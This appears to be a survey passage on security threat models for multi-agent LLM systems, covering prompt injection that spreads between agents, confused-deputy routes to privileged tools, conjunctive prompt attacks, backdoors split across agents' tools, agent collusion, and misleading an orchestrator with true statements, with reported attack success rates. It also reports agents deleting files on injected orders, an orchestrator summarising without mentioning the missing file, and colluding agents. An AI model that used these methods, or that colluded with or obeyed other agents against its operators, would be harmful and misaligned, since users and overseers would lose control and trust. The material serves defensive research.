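# Threat models for multi-agent LLM systems: colluding agents, adaptive attackers and long-horizon attacks

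## Multi-agent LLM systems and what a threat model specifies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task. The model reads the task, calls other software, reads the result and chooses the next step, often many times. In a multi-agent LLM system, two or more of these agents work together, and one agent's output affects what the others do. Developers have built such systems for software engineering, scientific research, finance and medical triage.

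Many security studies of multi-agent LLM systems assume an attacker who influences one agent, uses one fixed attack text and targets one short task. Real attackers may control and coordinate several agents, change their method after a failure, or spread an attack over weeks. Describing precisely what each of these abilities adds to the threat requires terms for both the systems and the attackers.

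### The parts of a system

A traveller asks a travel assistant to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, and to charge the card on file. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that splits a request into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. It sends the flight search to a flight agent, the room search to a hotel agent, and anything involving the traveller's profile or card to an account agent. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?*, which documents an open standard for communication between agents from different owners, also uses trip planning as its example. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes the same division into flight, hotel and account tasks. In both, the specialist agents are black boxes to the orchestrator. Another company may run the hotel agent, for example, and the orchestrator sees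 only its replies.

*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent down into a language model, a profile that sets its role, a set of tools and a memory. A tool is software that the agent can call, such as a flight database or a calculator. The account agent's payment tool is privileged, meaning that it can do something the other agents have no authority to do. A template is the fixed prompt text that wraps an agent's input. The hotel agent's template might state the agent's role and answer format, then leave a slot for the request. The traveller never sees this text, and if an outside firm runs the hotel agent, neither does the operator of the travel assistant.

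Persistent state is memory, files or other records that carry information from one step or session to a later one. Here it includes the traveller's profile (aisle seat, passport number, a hotel chain to avoid) and any notes the agents keep for the next trip. Some systems give each agent its own memory, and others let all agents read and write a shared store.

The topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. It can be drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each permitted direction. In a star, the three specialists exchange messages only with the orchestrator, which gives six arrows. A chain from orchestrator to flight agent to hotel agent to account agent has three. If all four agents can write to one another, there are twelve. The topology determines whether a message from the hotel agent must pass through the orchestrator to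 reach the account agent, as in the star, or can go there directly, as in the fully connected group.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, defines such a system as one with separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The definition does not depend on the number of language models. The travel assistant would still be multi-agent if one model powered all four of its agents, and a single agent that drafts, criticises and checks its own plan would not qualify, however many models it called.

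### How an injected instruction travels

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the text is in a user's own message, from indirect injection, where it is in a web page, email, document or tool response that the agent reads later. For example, a hotel owner who hides a command to booking software in a listing page is attempting indirect injection.

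David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models work. In an SQL injection attack on a website, an outsider's text runs as a database command. Developers can stop this because a database engine can keep data and commands apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the tokens before it, and nothing inside it enforces the rule that the listing is data and the traveller's request is an instruction. He therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as good practice eliminated SQL injection, and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

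In the mildest case, an injection affects only the agent that receives it, and the hotel agent recommends a bad hotel. With several agents, the hotel agent may repeat the injected instruction in its reply, and the next agent may act on it as a routine request. According to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found weaknesses of this kind over five months in systems used by JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, French government bodies and others. He calls the technique protocol pivoting because the attacker enters through one communication system and exploits the trust built into another. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) notes that Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards it as a variety of prompt injection.

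The most serious flaw with a published score, 8 out of 10, was in a Google tool that connects agents to databases. It was partly a conventional flaw, because the tool could follow a redirect to an internal network address without a proper check. Google has since fixed it. The score measures how severe the flaw was, not how often agents pass such instructions on.

An injection may also contain an instruction for the agent to copy it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found such injections (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the text into their own emails and files, though OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls.

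A message can keep influencing agents after they have processed it if its content is stored. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes a 16-day experiment with eight small virtual worlds of ten agents each. Some agents recognised malicious content and warned others about it, but still interacted with it. Some of the instructions ended up in agents' memories, and in one case an agent reopened a stored malicious address about 46 hours later. Someone inspecting that world right after the attack could have wrongly concluded that it was over.

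Attackers can also exploit joint decisions. An orchestrator often assigns one agent to check another's work, on the assumption that two reports are better evidence than one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page independently, confirmed its title and headings, and also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and summarised the page without mentioning the missing file. A single run cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a second report adds little evidence when both agents rely on the same poisoned source.

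The damage is usually greatest when the influence reaches a privileged tool. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes a short path in which injected text in public data alters the orchestrator's plan, and the orchestrator then gives private data to an agent that sends messages to the outside world. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested a longer path in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. An orchestrator chooses the next agent partly from status reports, such as that a task is complete, a file is unreadable or a permission is missing. In their attack, malicious content shaped one of these reports, so the orchestrator received the attacker's request as a benign agent's account of its own work and passed the job to an agent that could run code.

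In three open-source frameworks, a malicious web page got harmful code to run in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models, while earlier injection attacks almost never succeeded. In several cases, the code ran even though a sub-agent had refused to take part. The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The attack route deserves more attention than the percentages because it uses delegation between agents, so the attack can work even when no single agent is easy to compromise by injection.

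In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, in which a component with privileges makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker can do through an injection whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the travel assistant, whoever writes a hotel listing could therefore use the payment tool if the orchestrator relays what the hotel agent writes.

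### What a threat model must state

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants, for how long, and which property is to be protected. It begins with the attacker's position, the place where the influence starts. Yang and colleagues distinguish four:

- Outside content. The attacker controls material or services beyond the system's boundary, such as a hotel's listing page.
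- User. The attacker has an authorised account and types requests into the travel assistant like any customer.
- Member agent. The attacker controls one or more participating agents, for instance by running the company that supplies the hotel agent.
- Shared infrastructure. The attacker controls something that all agents depend on, such as the orchestrator, the message router or the common memory.

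An agent is compromised when an attacker influences its instructions, tools, memory or outputs. Compromise is different from the attacker's position, which is what the attacker controls at the start. An attacker who starts with only a web page may soon compromise a hotel agent, whereas one in the member position has a compromised agent from the outset.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much the entry point matters in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Injection succeeded in 19% of attempts through user input and 43% through tool outputs, while attacks succeeded in 31% through messages between agents and 28% on the orchestrator's coordination. The last two figures describe channels inside the system and should not be read as results for the member and infrastructure positions, because the attacker controls only content that some agent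 processes and never an agent itself. All four rates are also on the high side for the models involved, since Paul and Nandy ran each attack on three models, all now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and reported the highest rate.

Two attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. One supplier of a hotel agent may be able to change only the agent's replies, while another may also receive copies of the traveller's profile. Attackers' knowledge of the system varies independently of their capabilities. He and colleagues use three standard grades of knowledge. A black-box attacker knows no more than an ordinary user, a grey-box attacker knows or can infer part of the system, and a white-box attacker knows everything about it. The grey-box case probably fits a travel assistant best, because anyone can guess from its function that one agent reads hotel listings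 and another pays.

Duration covers how long the attacker can keep acting and how long the effects last, which may differ. The protected property is the easiest part to leave vague. He et al. group attackers' goals into harmful behaviour, exhausted resources, degraded performance and leaked private data, and each implies a property to defend. Yang et al. add that some properties exist only between agents. For example, if the travel assistant asks two agents whether a price is fair, the independence of their answers is worth protecting even when both are right. The threat model should also specify the party it protects, which is the traveller if a listing is malicious, or the operator and other customers if the traveller is malicious.

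A complete threat model for the travel assistant could look like this.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Outside content: the attacker owns a hotel and writes its listing page |
| Capabilities | Can put any text on that page; cannot write to an agent directly, edit a template or read messages between agents |
| Knowledge | Grey-box: knows that one agent reads listings and another handles payment; does not know the models, the templates or the topology |
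| Duration | One booking request; the page stays the same throughout, and the agents keep no notes afterwards |
| Protected property | Confidentiality of the traveller's passport and card details, which may leave the account agent only for a booking that the traveller has approved |

A defence that works under these entries may fail when one of them changes. For example, if the hotel owner also runs the hotel agent, a filter on incoming web pages does not help, because the attack no longer arrives through a web page.

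### Attack success rate

Most experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested cases in which the attack reaches a stated goal:

ASR = cases in which the attack reached its goal ÷ cases tested

The ASR depends on what counts as success and whether the rate is calculated per request or per traveller. Suppose 20 travellers make five requests each, and the hotel agent reads the malicious page every time. It passes the instruction on in 40 of the 100 requests, and card details leave the system in 10. The ASR is 40% if success means that the instruction spread and 10% if it means that card details leaked. If the ten leaks affect ten different travellers, the ASR per traveller is 50%.

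Published figures differ in this way. Paul and Nandy's 43% is the share of attempts in which the target agent acted outside its permitted scope, while the 45–64% reported by Triedman and colleagues is the share in which malicious code ran. The two figures are therefore not comparable. Yang and colleagues found the same problem across the evaluations they audited and ask authors to state the unit with the rate, as in "per-run ASR".

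### Three quantities that can vary

The threat model in the table describes a weak attacker because at most one agent reads the malicious page, the attacker never finds out what happened, and the attack ends with the booking. A stronger attacker can reach more agents, learn more about the results and continue for longer. Arif and colleagues study a single compromised agent and name much the same three extensions as outside their scope.

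One quantity that a threat model specifies is the number of compromised agents. If a single reseller supplies both the flight agent and the hotel agent, the two can support each other's false claims about prices, and their reports to the orchestrator will agree. Agents collude when they coordinate towards an objective that the operator has not authorised, and the agents that take part form a coalition. Several agents can also be compromised without colluding. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, both sub-agents that deleted the file were compromised, but only because each had read the same page. Yang and colleagues point out that if a system can create new agents while it runs, the fraction under an attacker's control can change during a task.

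A threat model also specifies how much the attacker learns. An adaptive attacker uses feedback from the system under test to change its next attempt. The hotel owner, for example, could watch which versions of the listing bring in bookings and rewrite the page accordingly, without access to the assistant's internals. A large collection of attack texts is still a fixed attack if all of them were written beforehand, because no feedback shapes the next attempt.

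The last quantity is time. In a long-horizon attack, the harmful result depends on several steps or sessions. A false note about a preferred payment method could enter the traveller's profile in January and have no effect until the account agent reads it in March. A test that ends with the January booking would record no attack. The three quantities can also rise together, as when a coalition tries one approach per trip and keeps its findings in the shared memory.

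## What studies of one compromised agent show, and what they hold fixed

A single compromised agent can do harm even if a reviewer who inspects it finds nothing wrong. Arif and colleagues set out to show this with a conjunctive prompt attack, which uses two pieces of text that are harmless apart but harmful together. One is a key, a short string in the user's request. The other is an addition to the hidden template of one specialist agent. In the travel assistant, the key might be in a question about the traveller's rewards balance, and the altered template in the account agent. The attack works only if the orchestrator sends the question to the account agent, which then reads both pieces and misbehaves.

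The attacker both writes the user's request and has tampered with an agent that an outside firm supplies. They cannot change the models, the orchestrator or the routing, which is the orchestrator's choice of agent for each part of a request.

### The activation condition and the test

Call the parts of a split request segments: s₁, s₂ and so on. Write k for the key, aⱼ for the agent that receives segment j, and a* for the compromised agent. The two pieces of the attack meet if and only if, for some segment j,

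k is in sⱼ and aⱼ = a*.

Even then, the model may ignore the altered template. The ASR is therefore the probability that the segment with the key reaches the compromised agent, multiplied by the probability that the template works once the segment has arrived. If the segment arrives in half of all requests and the template then works 80% of the time, the ASR is 40%.

Arif and colleagues ran their system in four regimes to check that neither piece does harm alone. The rates below are for GPT-5-mini, with the key given the strongest influence on routing that they tested.

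| Regime | Key in the request | Altered template in the agent | ASR per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | 0% |
| Key only | Yes | No | 5% |
| Template only | No | Yes | 3% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 73% |

The main experiments used three small open models, with 50 episodes per configuration. Agents were drawn from a pool of 20 role descriptions, and one agent was compromised. The topologies were a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph, in which paths can branch and rejoin but not loop. Arif and colleagues first ran the attack untuned, then optimised it on a mathematical approximation of the system by choosing which segment carried the key, where the added text sat in the template and how strongly the key attracted the router. The table gives the mean ASR over the three topologies, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

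| Model | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.23 (0.10–0.40) | 0.60 (0.40–1.00) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 (0.10–0.40) | 0.60 (0.40–1.00) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.33 (0.20–0.40) | 0.65 (0.30–1.00) |

Before optimisation, no topology was the weakest for every model. Gemma-2B was most exposed in the acyclic graph, and Mistral-7B in the star and the chain. With 50 episodes, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence about topology. The rise after optimisation is too large and consistent to be noise.

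### The simulated router and the marker string

Arif and colleagues published the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It carefully demonstrates a mechanism, but its percentages depend on some generous choices, especially in the router.

The router is a formula. The probability that it sends segment s to the compromised agent is

Pr(a = a* | s) = α·A(s) + ρ·A(s)·K(s), capped at 1.

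Here A(s) is 1 if the segment concerns the user's account, K(s) is 1 if it contains the key, and each is 0 otherwise. α is the probability that the system sends an account question without the key to this agent, and the routing bias ρ is how much the key raises that probability. If α is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, an account question goes to the compromised agent 20% of the time without the key and 70% of the time with it. A key in the flight segment never reaches that agent, so finding the best place for the key mostly means putting it in the account question.

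In the threat model, the attacker cannot control routing but does set ρ. Arif and colleagues reconcile the two by treating ρ as the effect of well-chosen wording on the router. This is reasonable, since a router that works by keywords or text similarity does respond to wording. However, the experiments set ρ as a number in a simulator, without finding wording that would produce it.

The choice matters because the attack's success rate depends heavily on ρ, the attacker's assumed influence over the router. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 22% of episodes at a ρ of 0, in 51% at 0.4 and in 73% at 0.8. Llama-4-Scout, a larger open model, gave 19%, 47% and 69%. An attacker with no influence over the router would therefore succeed about one time in five, and any success above that rate depends on influence that the experiments assume. The paper describes its router as abstract and presents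 the results as evidence of a class of weakness, not as a claim about any deployed product.

They also report a correlation of 0.995 between predicted and measured success, but this is little evidence for the approximation behind the optimisation. To get the prediction for this check, they multiplied the measured rate at which the key reached the compromised agent by the measured rate at which the attack then worked. By the definition of conditional probability, that product is the success rate itself, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

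Success was also defined narrowly: an episode counted if the compromised agent's output contained a reserved marker string. This makes the test easy to repeat, but an agent that prints a marker has not leaked a passport number or charged a card. Restricting agents to an approved list of tools lowered the ASR on GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, but the remaining 62% may overstate the harm that would get through. The list is meant to block harmful tool calls, and an agent can print a marker without calling any tool. Giving each agent only the segment it needed lowered the ASR to 58%. Separate models that screen text for attacks caught some of the untuned attempts and far fewer of the optimised ones.

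Arif and colleagues' detailed results for the fully optimised attack include template-only rates of 40% for Gemma-2B, 50% for Mistral-7B and 20% for LLaMA3-8B, each in at least one topology. These rates conflict with their statement that false activations stay near zero after optimisation. In those cases the altered agent often misbehaved without the key, so an operator who tested it on ordinary requests would have a good chance of noticing. Template-only rates were much lower on GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout, at 2–4%.

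An appendix adds to the confusion with a stricter rule that counts an episode only if the key is present. Under that rule, a template-only rate would be zero by definition, so the published rates are presumably based on the marker alone.

Even so, an attacker can split an attack between a request and a template, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it. How often this would work against a real orchestrator is still unknown.

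### Attackers who control only content

An attacker can compromise a multi-agent system without supplying any of its agents. In the 2025 experiments by Triedman and colleagues, every agent started out benign and the attacker controlled only a web page or a file. With GPT-4o, a malicious web page led the system to run harmful code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The rate was lowest for Magentic-One, an orchestrator in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, and highest for MetaGPT. Each rate covers 60 trials: two wordings of the user's request, three versions of a misleading error message, and ten repetitions of each combination.

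This study's measure of success is closer to real harm than a marker in an agent's reply. The researchers modified the agent that executes code so that it wrote a unique string to a file when it would otherwise have run the attacker's program. They also measured how the model responded when a user directly asked it to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied, but it regularly complied when the request came back to it as another agent's status report.

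Small changes in how the attack reached the system greatly changed its success rate. In MetaGPT with GPT-4o, the attack worked in 90% of trials through a web page and in 8% through a local file.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, looked at trust between agents more directly. They gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware. Seventeen models installed it when the instruction was in the prompt, and 15 when it was in a document that the agent looked up. All 18 installed it when another agent asked, including those that had refused the identical command from the other sources. These figures count models, so 18 out of 18 (100%) does not mean that every attempt worked.

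The 2026 results on newer models are mixed and depend heavily on the kind of attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested three well-known injection formats on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none succeeded in more than 5% of cases. Attacks written by hand for each scenario did only slightly better, at 2–6%.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports more worrying results for indirect attacks that plant content relevant to the agent's task, such as a changed recipient for a confidential email or a damaging admission in a legal filing. When each model ran in its own developer's agent framework, these attacks succeeded in 66% of cases against GPT-5.2, 58% against GPT-5.4 and just under 10% against Claude Opus 4.6. They succeeded in only 31% of cases against an open model with 120 billion parameters, partly because it could not hold enough text in context and missed the injected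 content, so a low ASR does not necessarily show good judgement.

Neither of these results isolates the effect of having several agents. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, come closest. They kept the task, model, tools and browser the same and changed only whether one agent or several did the work. The attacker controlled only web pages. One of the three attacks uses what the agents reveal about their roles to make them pass a task back and forth until the system stalls. A single agent is immune because it has no other agent to pass the task to. Against multi-agent systems, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. None of these three models detected it without extra warnings in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it in 92% of runs.

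Malla and Siby conclude that resistance depends mostly on the model. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, instead blame the architecture, since all three models they tested did badly. They attacked a ten-agent pipeline running on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Instructions in retrieved content spread through the pipeline in 61–72% of runs, and false signals that the work was complete stopped it early in 81–86%. The pipeline restored a correct answer in at most 22% of cases.

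The evidence from *From Monoliths to Swarms* seems stronger on this point. A change of outcome between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in an otherwise unchanged system must come from the model, whereas three models might all fail in one pipeline because all three are weak. Architecture still matters, since the stalling attack works only with several agents, but a better model may detect it. The 2026 figures come from different attacks with different definitions of success, so they don't show whether the 2025 code-execution attack would still work at close to its old rate.

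### What more compromised agents do to the odds

A simple calculation shows what happens when the number of compromised agents rises and nothing else changes. Suppose that a system has 20 agents and sends each request to one of them at random. If one agent is compromised, a request reaches it with probability 1/20, or 5%. If three are compromised, the probability of reaching any of them is 3/20, or 15%. Over ten independent requests, the chance of reaching a compromised agent at least once is

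- with one compromised agent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%;
- with three compromised agents, 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

These are probabilities of exposure to an attack, which may still fail. If the attack succeeds in 80% of exposures, the chance of at least one success over ten requests falls to about 34% with one compromised agent and 72% with three.

Three unrelated attackers with one agent each would produce the same 15% without any cooperation between the agents. A higher ASR with three compromised agents than with one therefore does not by itself show an effect of collusion. To show one, an experiment would have to compare three compromised agents that can coordinate with three that cannot.

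Random routing can even hinder a coalition. Suppose three of 20 agents are compromised, and the system splits each request into three segments and routes each one independently. At least one segment reaches a compromised agent in 39% of requests. If the attack needs at least two segments to reach compromised agents, it can succeed in only 6% of requests. A plan that needs several members is harder to carry out than one that any member can complete alone, unless the members can influence who gets the work.

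The assumption of independence is also fragile, because most orchestrators choose an agent by subject rather than at random. The travel assistant sends every card payment to the account agent, so every payment reaches an attacker who controls that agent, and none reaches an attacker who controls the flight agent. The tester would therefore learn no more from ten payments than from one.

### What the experiments hold fixed

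Arif and colleagues leave out the stronger cases of "multiple colluding agents, adaptive templates, or attacks that evolve over long interaction horizons". Most of the other experiments share at least some of these limits. The table lists the main assumptions and the adversary that violates each one.

| Assumption | How it appears in the experiments | Adversary that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends with the task | Arif and colleagues count what happens within one episode | Long-horizon attacker |
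| Earlier runs leave nothing behind | Triedman and colleagues repeat each variant ten times and treat the trials as separate | Long-horizon attacker |
| The attack text is ready before the test | Bappy and colleagues use three preset variants of each attack | Adaptive attacker |
| The attacker learns nothing from a failure | Arif and colleagues fix the key and template before testing them | Adaptive attacker |
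| There is one way in | In the multi-agent tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, only one agent has contact with the outside | Coalition |
| The other agents report honestly | Arif and colleagues give every agent but one a clean template | Coalition |

When a test ends is the easiest assumption to overlook, because every test has to stop somewhere. Triedman and colleagues describe a single AutoGen session in which the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder, found a malicious file and executed it. A test that stopped when the task was complete would have missed the execution. If agents keep notes between sessions, the trials are also no longer independent, since what an agent stores in one may change the next. The 40% in the routing calculation would then understate the danger, because a single hit could affect every later request.

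An optimised attack can look like an adaptive one even if it uses no feedback from the test. The conjunctive study optimises its attack on an approximation of the system before the test begins, then keeps the key and template the same through all 50 episodes, whatever happens in them. Against an adaptive attacker, the 5% in the routing calculation would rise as the attacker learned how the orchestrator assigns work, and a rate measured with fixed text would be of little use for predicting how far.

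A coalition breaks the assumption that the remaining agents report honestly. Bappy and colleagues partly address this case with an attack in which impostors replace legitimate agents. In its most severe form, the impostors hold two of three parallel positions. The attack succeeded in 76–78% of runs across its variants. But the impostors deliver content prepared in advance, so the result mostly reflects how many positions the attacker holds. It does not show what the impostors could gain by coordinating their reports.

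## What counts as collusion between agents

Agents collude only if they coordinate towards an unauthorised objective, so two compromised agents in the same pipeline are not necessarily colluding. A tester can easily count compromised agents, but it is much harder to establish whether they are coordinating, and researchers disagree about what coordination requires.

### The parts of the definition

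Suppose that one reseller supplies both the flight agent and the hotel agent in the travel assistant, and that the two agents push an overpriced package. The flight agent falsely reports that only Friday's flight has seats left. The hotel agent then reports that only the reseller's own hotel has rooms from Friday. The two agents are colluding because all of the following hold:

- At least two agents take part. A single agent that sends two misleading messages is not a coalition.
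- They share an objective that the operator has not authorised. Agents that coordinate to find the traveller a cheaper trip are doing their job.
- Their actions depend on one another. If the flight agent had chosen Saturday, the hotel agent would have made its claim about Saturday. The dependence can come from messages during the task, or from a plan that gave each agent its part beforehand.

Here, an agent has an objective if it changes what it does in order to reach the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it wants anything. If the reseller's hotel fills up, a hotel agent that shares the reseller's objective will promote another property that pays the reseller a commission, while an agent that only repeats a planted sentence will keep advertising rooms that are no longer available.

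The definition does not require secrecy, false statements or any gain for the agents. Each of these appears in some accounts of collusion, but requiring any of them would exclude attacks that matter.

### Definitions in the literature

*TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on four-agent systems, defines collusion by the instructions that the agents receive. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, write pᵢ for the system prompt of agent i, the standing instructions that set its role. An attacker picks a set C of agents and adds text δᵢ to the prompt of each one, telling them to cooperate towards a harmful goal. The other agents keep their original prompts. For a user's request q, the attacker tries to maximise

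Pr[ M(q, O, T, {pᵢ + δᵢ : i in C} ∪ {pᵢ : i not in C}) = aₘ ].

M is the whole system, O is what the agents observe as they act, T is their tools (including some the attacker added), and aₘ is the harmful action.

This definition is convenient for an experiment because the tester knows exactly which agents are supposed to collude, but it does not ensure that they do. One agent might carry out aₘ alone while its partner ignores the added text, and the test would still record a success. The definition also allows a coalition with a single member, since C can contain "one or more agents". It excludes agents that coordinate without anyone having altered their prompts to make them do so, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

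TAMAS lists contradicting agents as a separate attack, in which two agents with similar jobs deliberately give conflicting information so that the task stalls. If the agents plan the conflict together, they are colluding under the definition used here, even though they appear to disagree.

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) specifies what colluders can see and do. The attackers can read only the public conversation, not the private prompts or internals of the benign agents. They cannot change code or past records, so they can influence the group only through what they write. They have three strategies. In false consensus, they endorse one another and challenge anyone who disagrees. In targeted suppression, they all cast doubt on one agent until the group stops trusting it. In group exclusion, they reject everything that outsiders say.

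None of these strategies needs a hidden channel, since an attacker can read its partner's last message and support it. The two threat models fit together fairly well because TAMAS describes how a harmful objective gets into several agents, and GroupGuard describes how agents that already have one can coordinate openly.

Other definitions start from the damage. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, study cooperative tasks with a numerical score, such as allocating software tickets or transferring hospital patients. Let F be the score that the operator wants to maximise, x* the outcome in normal operation, and x′ the outcome when a coalition of at least two agents departs from it. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

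F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, for some Δ > 0.

If the normal score is 100 and the coalition's choices reduce it to 85, the coalition is Δ-collusive for every Δ up to 15. The accompanying text requires the agents to coordinate, but the inequality measures only the loss, which two incompetent agents could also cause. A coalition could also benefit its members without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure coalition advantage, which is how much closer the members come to their own best results than the other agents do to theirs.

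Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) define collusion as a change in behaviour that leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off, according to the summary in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). This definition excludes sabotage that leaves the colluders worse off, which Colosseum includes among its tests. A security definition should not require the agents to gain, because a saboteur's objective is unauthorised even when pursuing it leaves the saboteur worse off.

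### Five things that resemble collusion

Two compromised agents may pursue the same harmful result without coordinating. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a group of agents discussing whether to remove a necessary safety check from some code. When two malicious agents separately make unrelated arguments for removing it, a benign agent refutes both. When the two back the same argument, they persuade another agent. Both cases have the same number of attackers with the same goal, and differ only in whether the attackers' actions depend on each other.

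**Correlated failure.** Agents can go wrong together because they share a model, a prompt or a source, as when the two sub-agents each deleted a file after reading the same web page. Yang and colleagues group this with collusion under "loss of independence", because in both cases an operator who counts agreeing reports will overestimate the evidence. The remedies differ because a second source would fix a correlated failure, but colluding agents could misreport both sources.

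**Spread of an injection.** When the hotel agent passes an injected instruction to the account agent, the account agent's action depends on the hotel agent's. This is not collusion, because the influence runs only one way. The hotel agent would have sent the same text whatever the account agent did with it. The spread can become collusion if the instruction tells its recipients to work together and they begin adjusting to one another.

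In a Sybil attack, one attacker operates many identities. A hotel owner who opens 20 reviewer accounts and writes every review is still a single decision-maker. The accounts become a coalition only if a separate agent runs each one, reads what the others post and chooses its own reply. The two cases may look identical to a reader who counts reviews, but a check that finds one owner behind 20 accounts will not catch 20 agents with different owners.

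**Copying a peer's rule-breaking.** Suppose the flight agent skips the traveller's approval to save time, and the hotel agent sees this in a shared log and starts doing the same. Rose and colleagues would probably count this as collusion if the result is harmful. They require communication between the agents, but observing another agent's past actions is enough. Under the definition used here it is not collusion, because the flight agent would skip approval whether or not anyone followed.

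The boundary is less clear when agents respond to each other repeatedly. Rose and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents that set prices settled above the competitive level without being told to collude. If two sellers each keep their price high because they expect the other to respond to a price cut with its own, each seller's choice depends on the other's, and they have in effect agreed. There is no such agreement if a seller copies a high price and would keep it whatever the other did.

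### A backdoor divided among tools

A backdoor is a hidden function that stays inactive until a particular condition occurs. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor among the tools of several agents. The attacker controls some of the tools, writes the user's request and can read the agents' memories after the task. When an agent calls an altered tool, the tool does its normal work and adds an encrypted fragment of a program to its answer. After the agents finish the task, the attacker's own software collects the fragments from their memories and runs the program.

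Zhu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of 100 tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the program copied synthetic private data to an isolated store. It succeeded in 95–100% of cases, and the agents completed their legitimate tasks about as often as before.

A later reimplementation succeeded much less often. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used five smaller open models and a program that needed all four fragments to run. At least one fragment entered the system in 981 runs, and the program ran in 428 of them, an attack success rate of 43.6%. The rate was 14.5% for the weakest model and 72.1% for the strongest. It also varied with the tools available. For one model with four billion parameters, it was 84% with web-style tools and 19% with a database.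 The earlier figure of more than 95% is therefore specific to the models tested and to requests written to trigger the attack.

In the terms used here, the agents in this attack are compromised, because an attacker influences their tools, but they do not collude. The attack needs contributions from several agents, but the attacker did all the coordinating in advance, and none of the agents has the attacker's objective. Their prompts are unaltered, they cannot read the fragments, and if one altered tool is unavailable, no agent looks for another way to supply the missing piece.

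Two further facts support this reading. Fernandez Arias and colleagues describe another attack, SkillTrojan, that divides an encrypted program in much the same way inside a single agent, so the method doesn't require several agents. They also found that, when the encrypted text stood out, a detector given only the latest step caught as many attacks as one given the whole run so far. The evidence was in the tools' outputs rather than in any relation between the agents.

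The backdoor fits better with the conjunctive prompt attack, in which a key and an altered template are harmless on their own but harmful together. Both are composition attacks, which cause harm by combining parts. The agents that carry the parts don't need to know about the attack.

### Misleading a group with true statements

Colluding agents can mislead an orchestrator without lying. Suppose the reseller wants the orchestrator to avoid a rival airline. The flight agent reports that the airline cancelled 12 flights on Monday, and the hotel agent mentions that its finance director resigned on Tuesday. Both reports are true, but they omit that a storm caused the cancellations and that the director had reached retirement age. The orchestrator concludes that the airline is about to fail.

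Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define the two halves of this attack. Each piece of evidence e satisfies local truth if it is consistent with what really happened. The collection E is a global lie if it makes a false explanation more believable than the true one:

P(false explanation | E) > P(true explanation | E).

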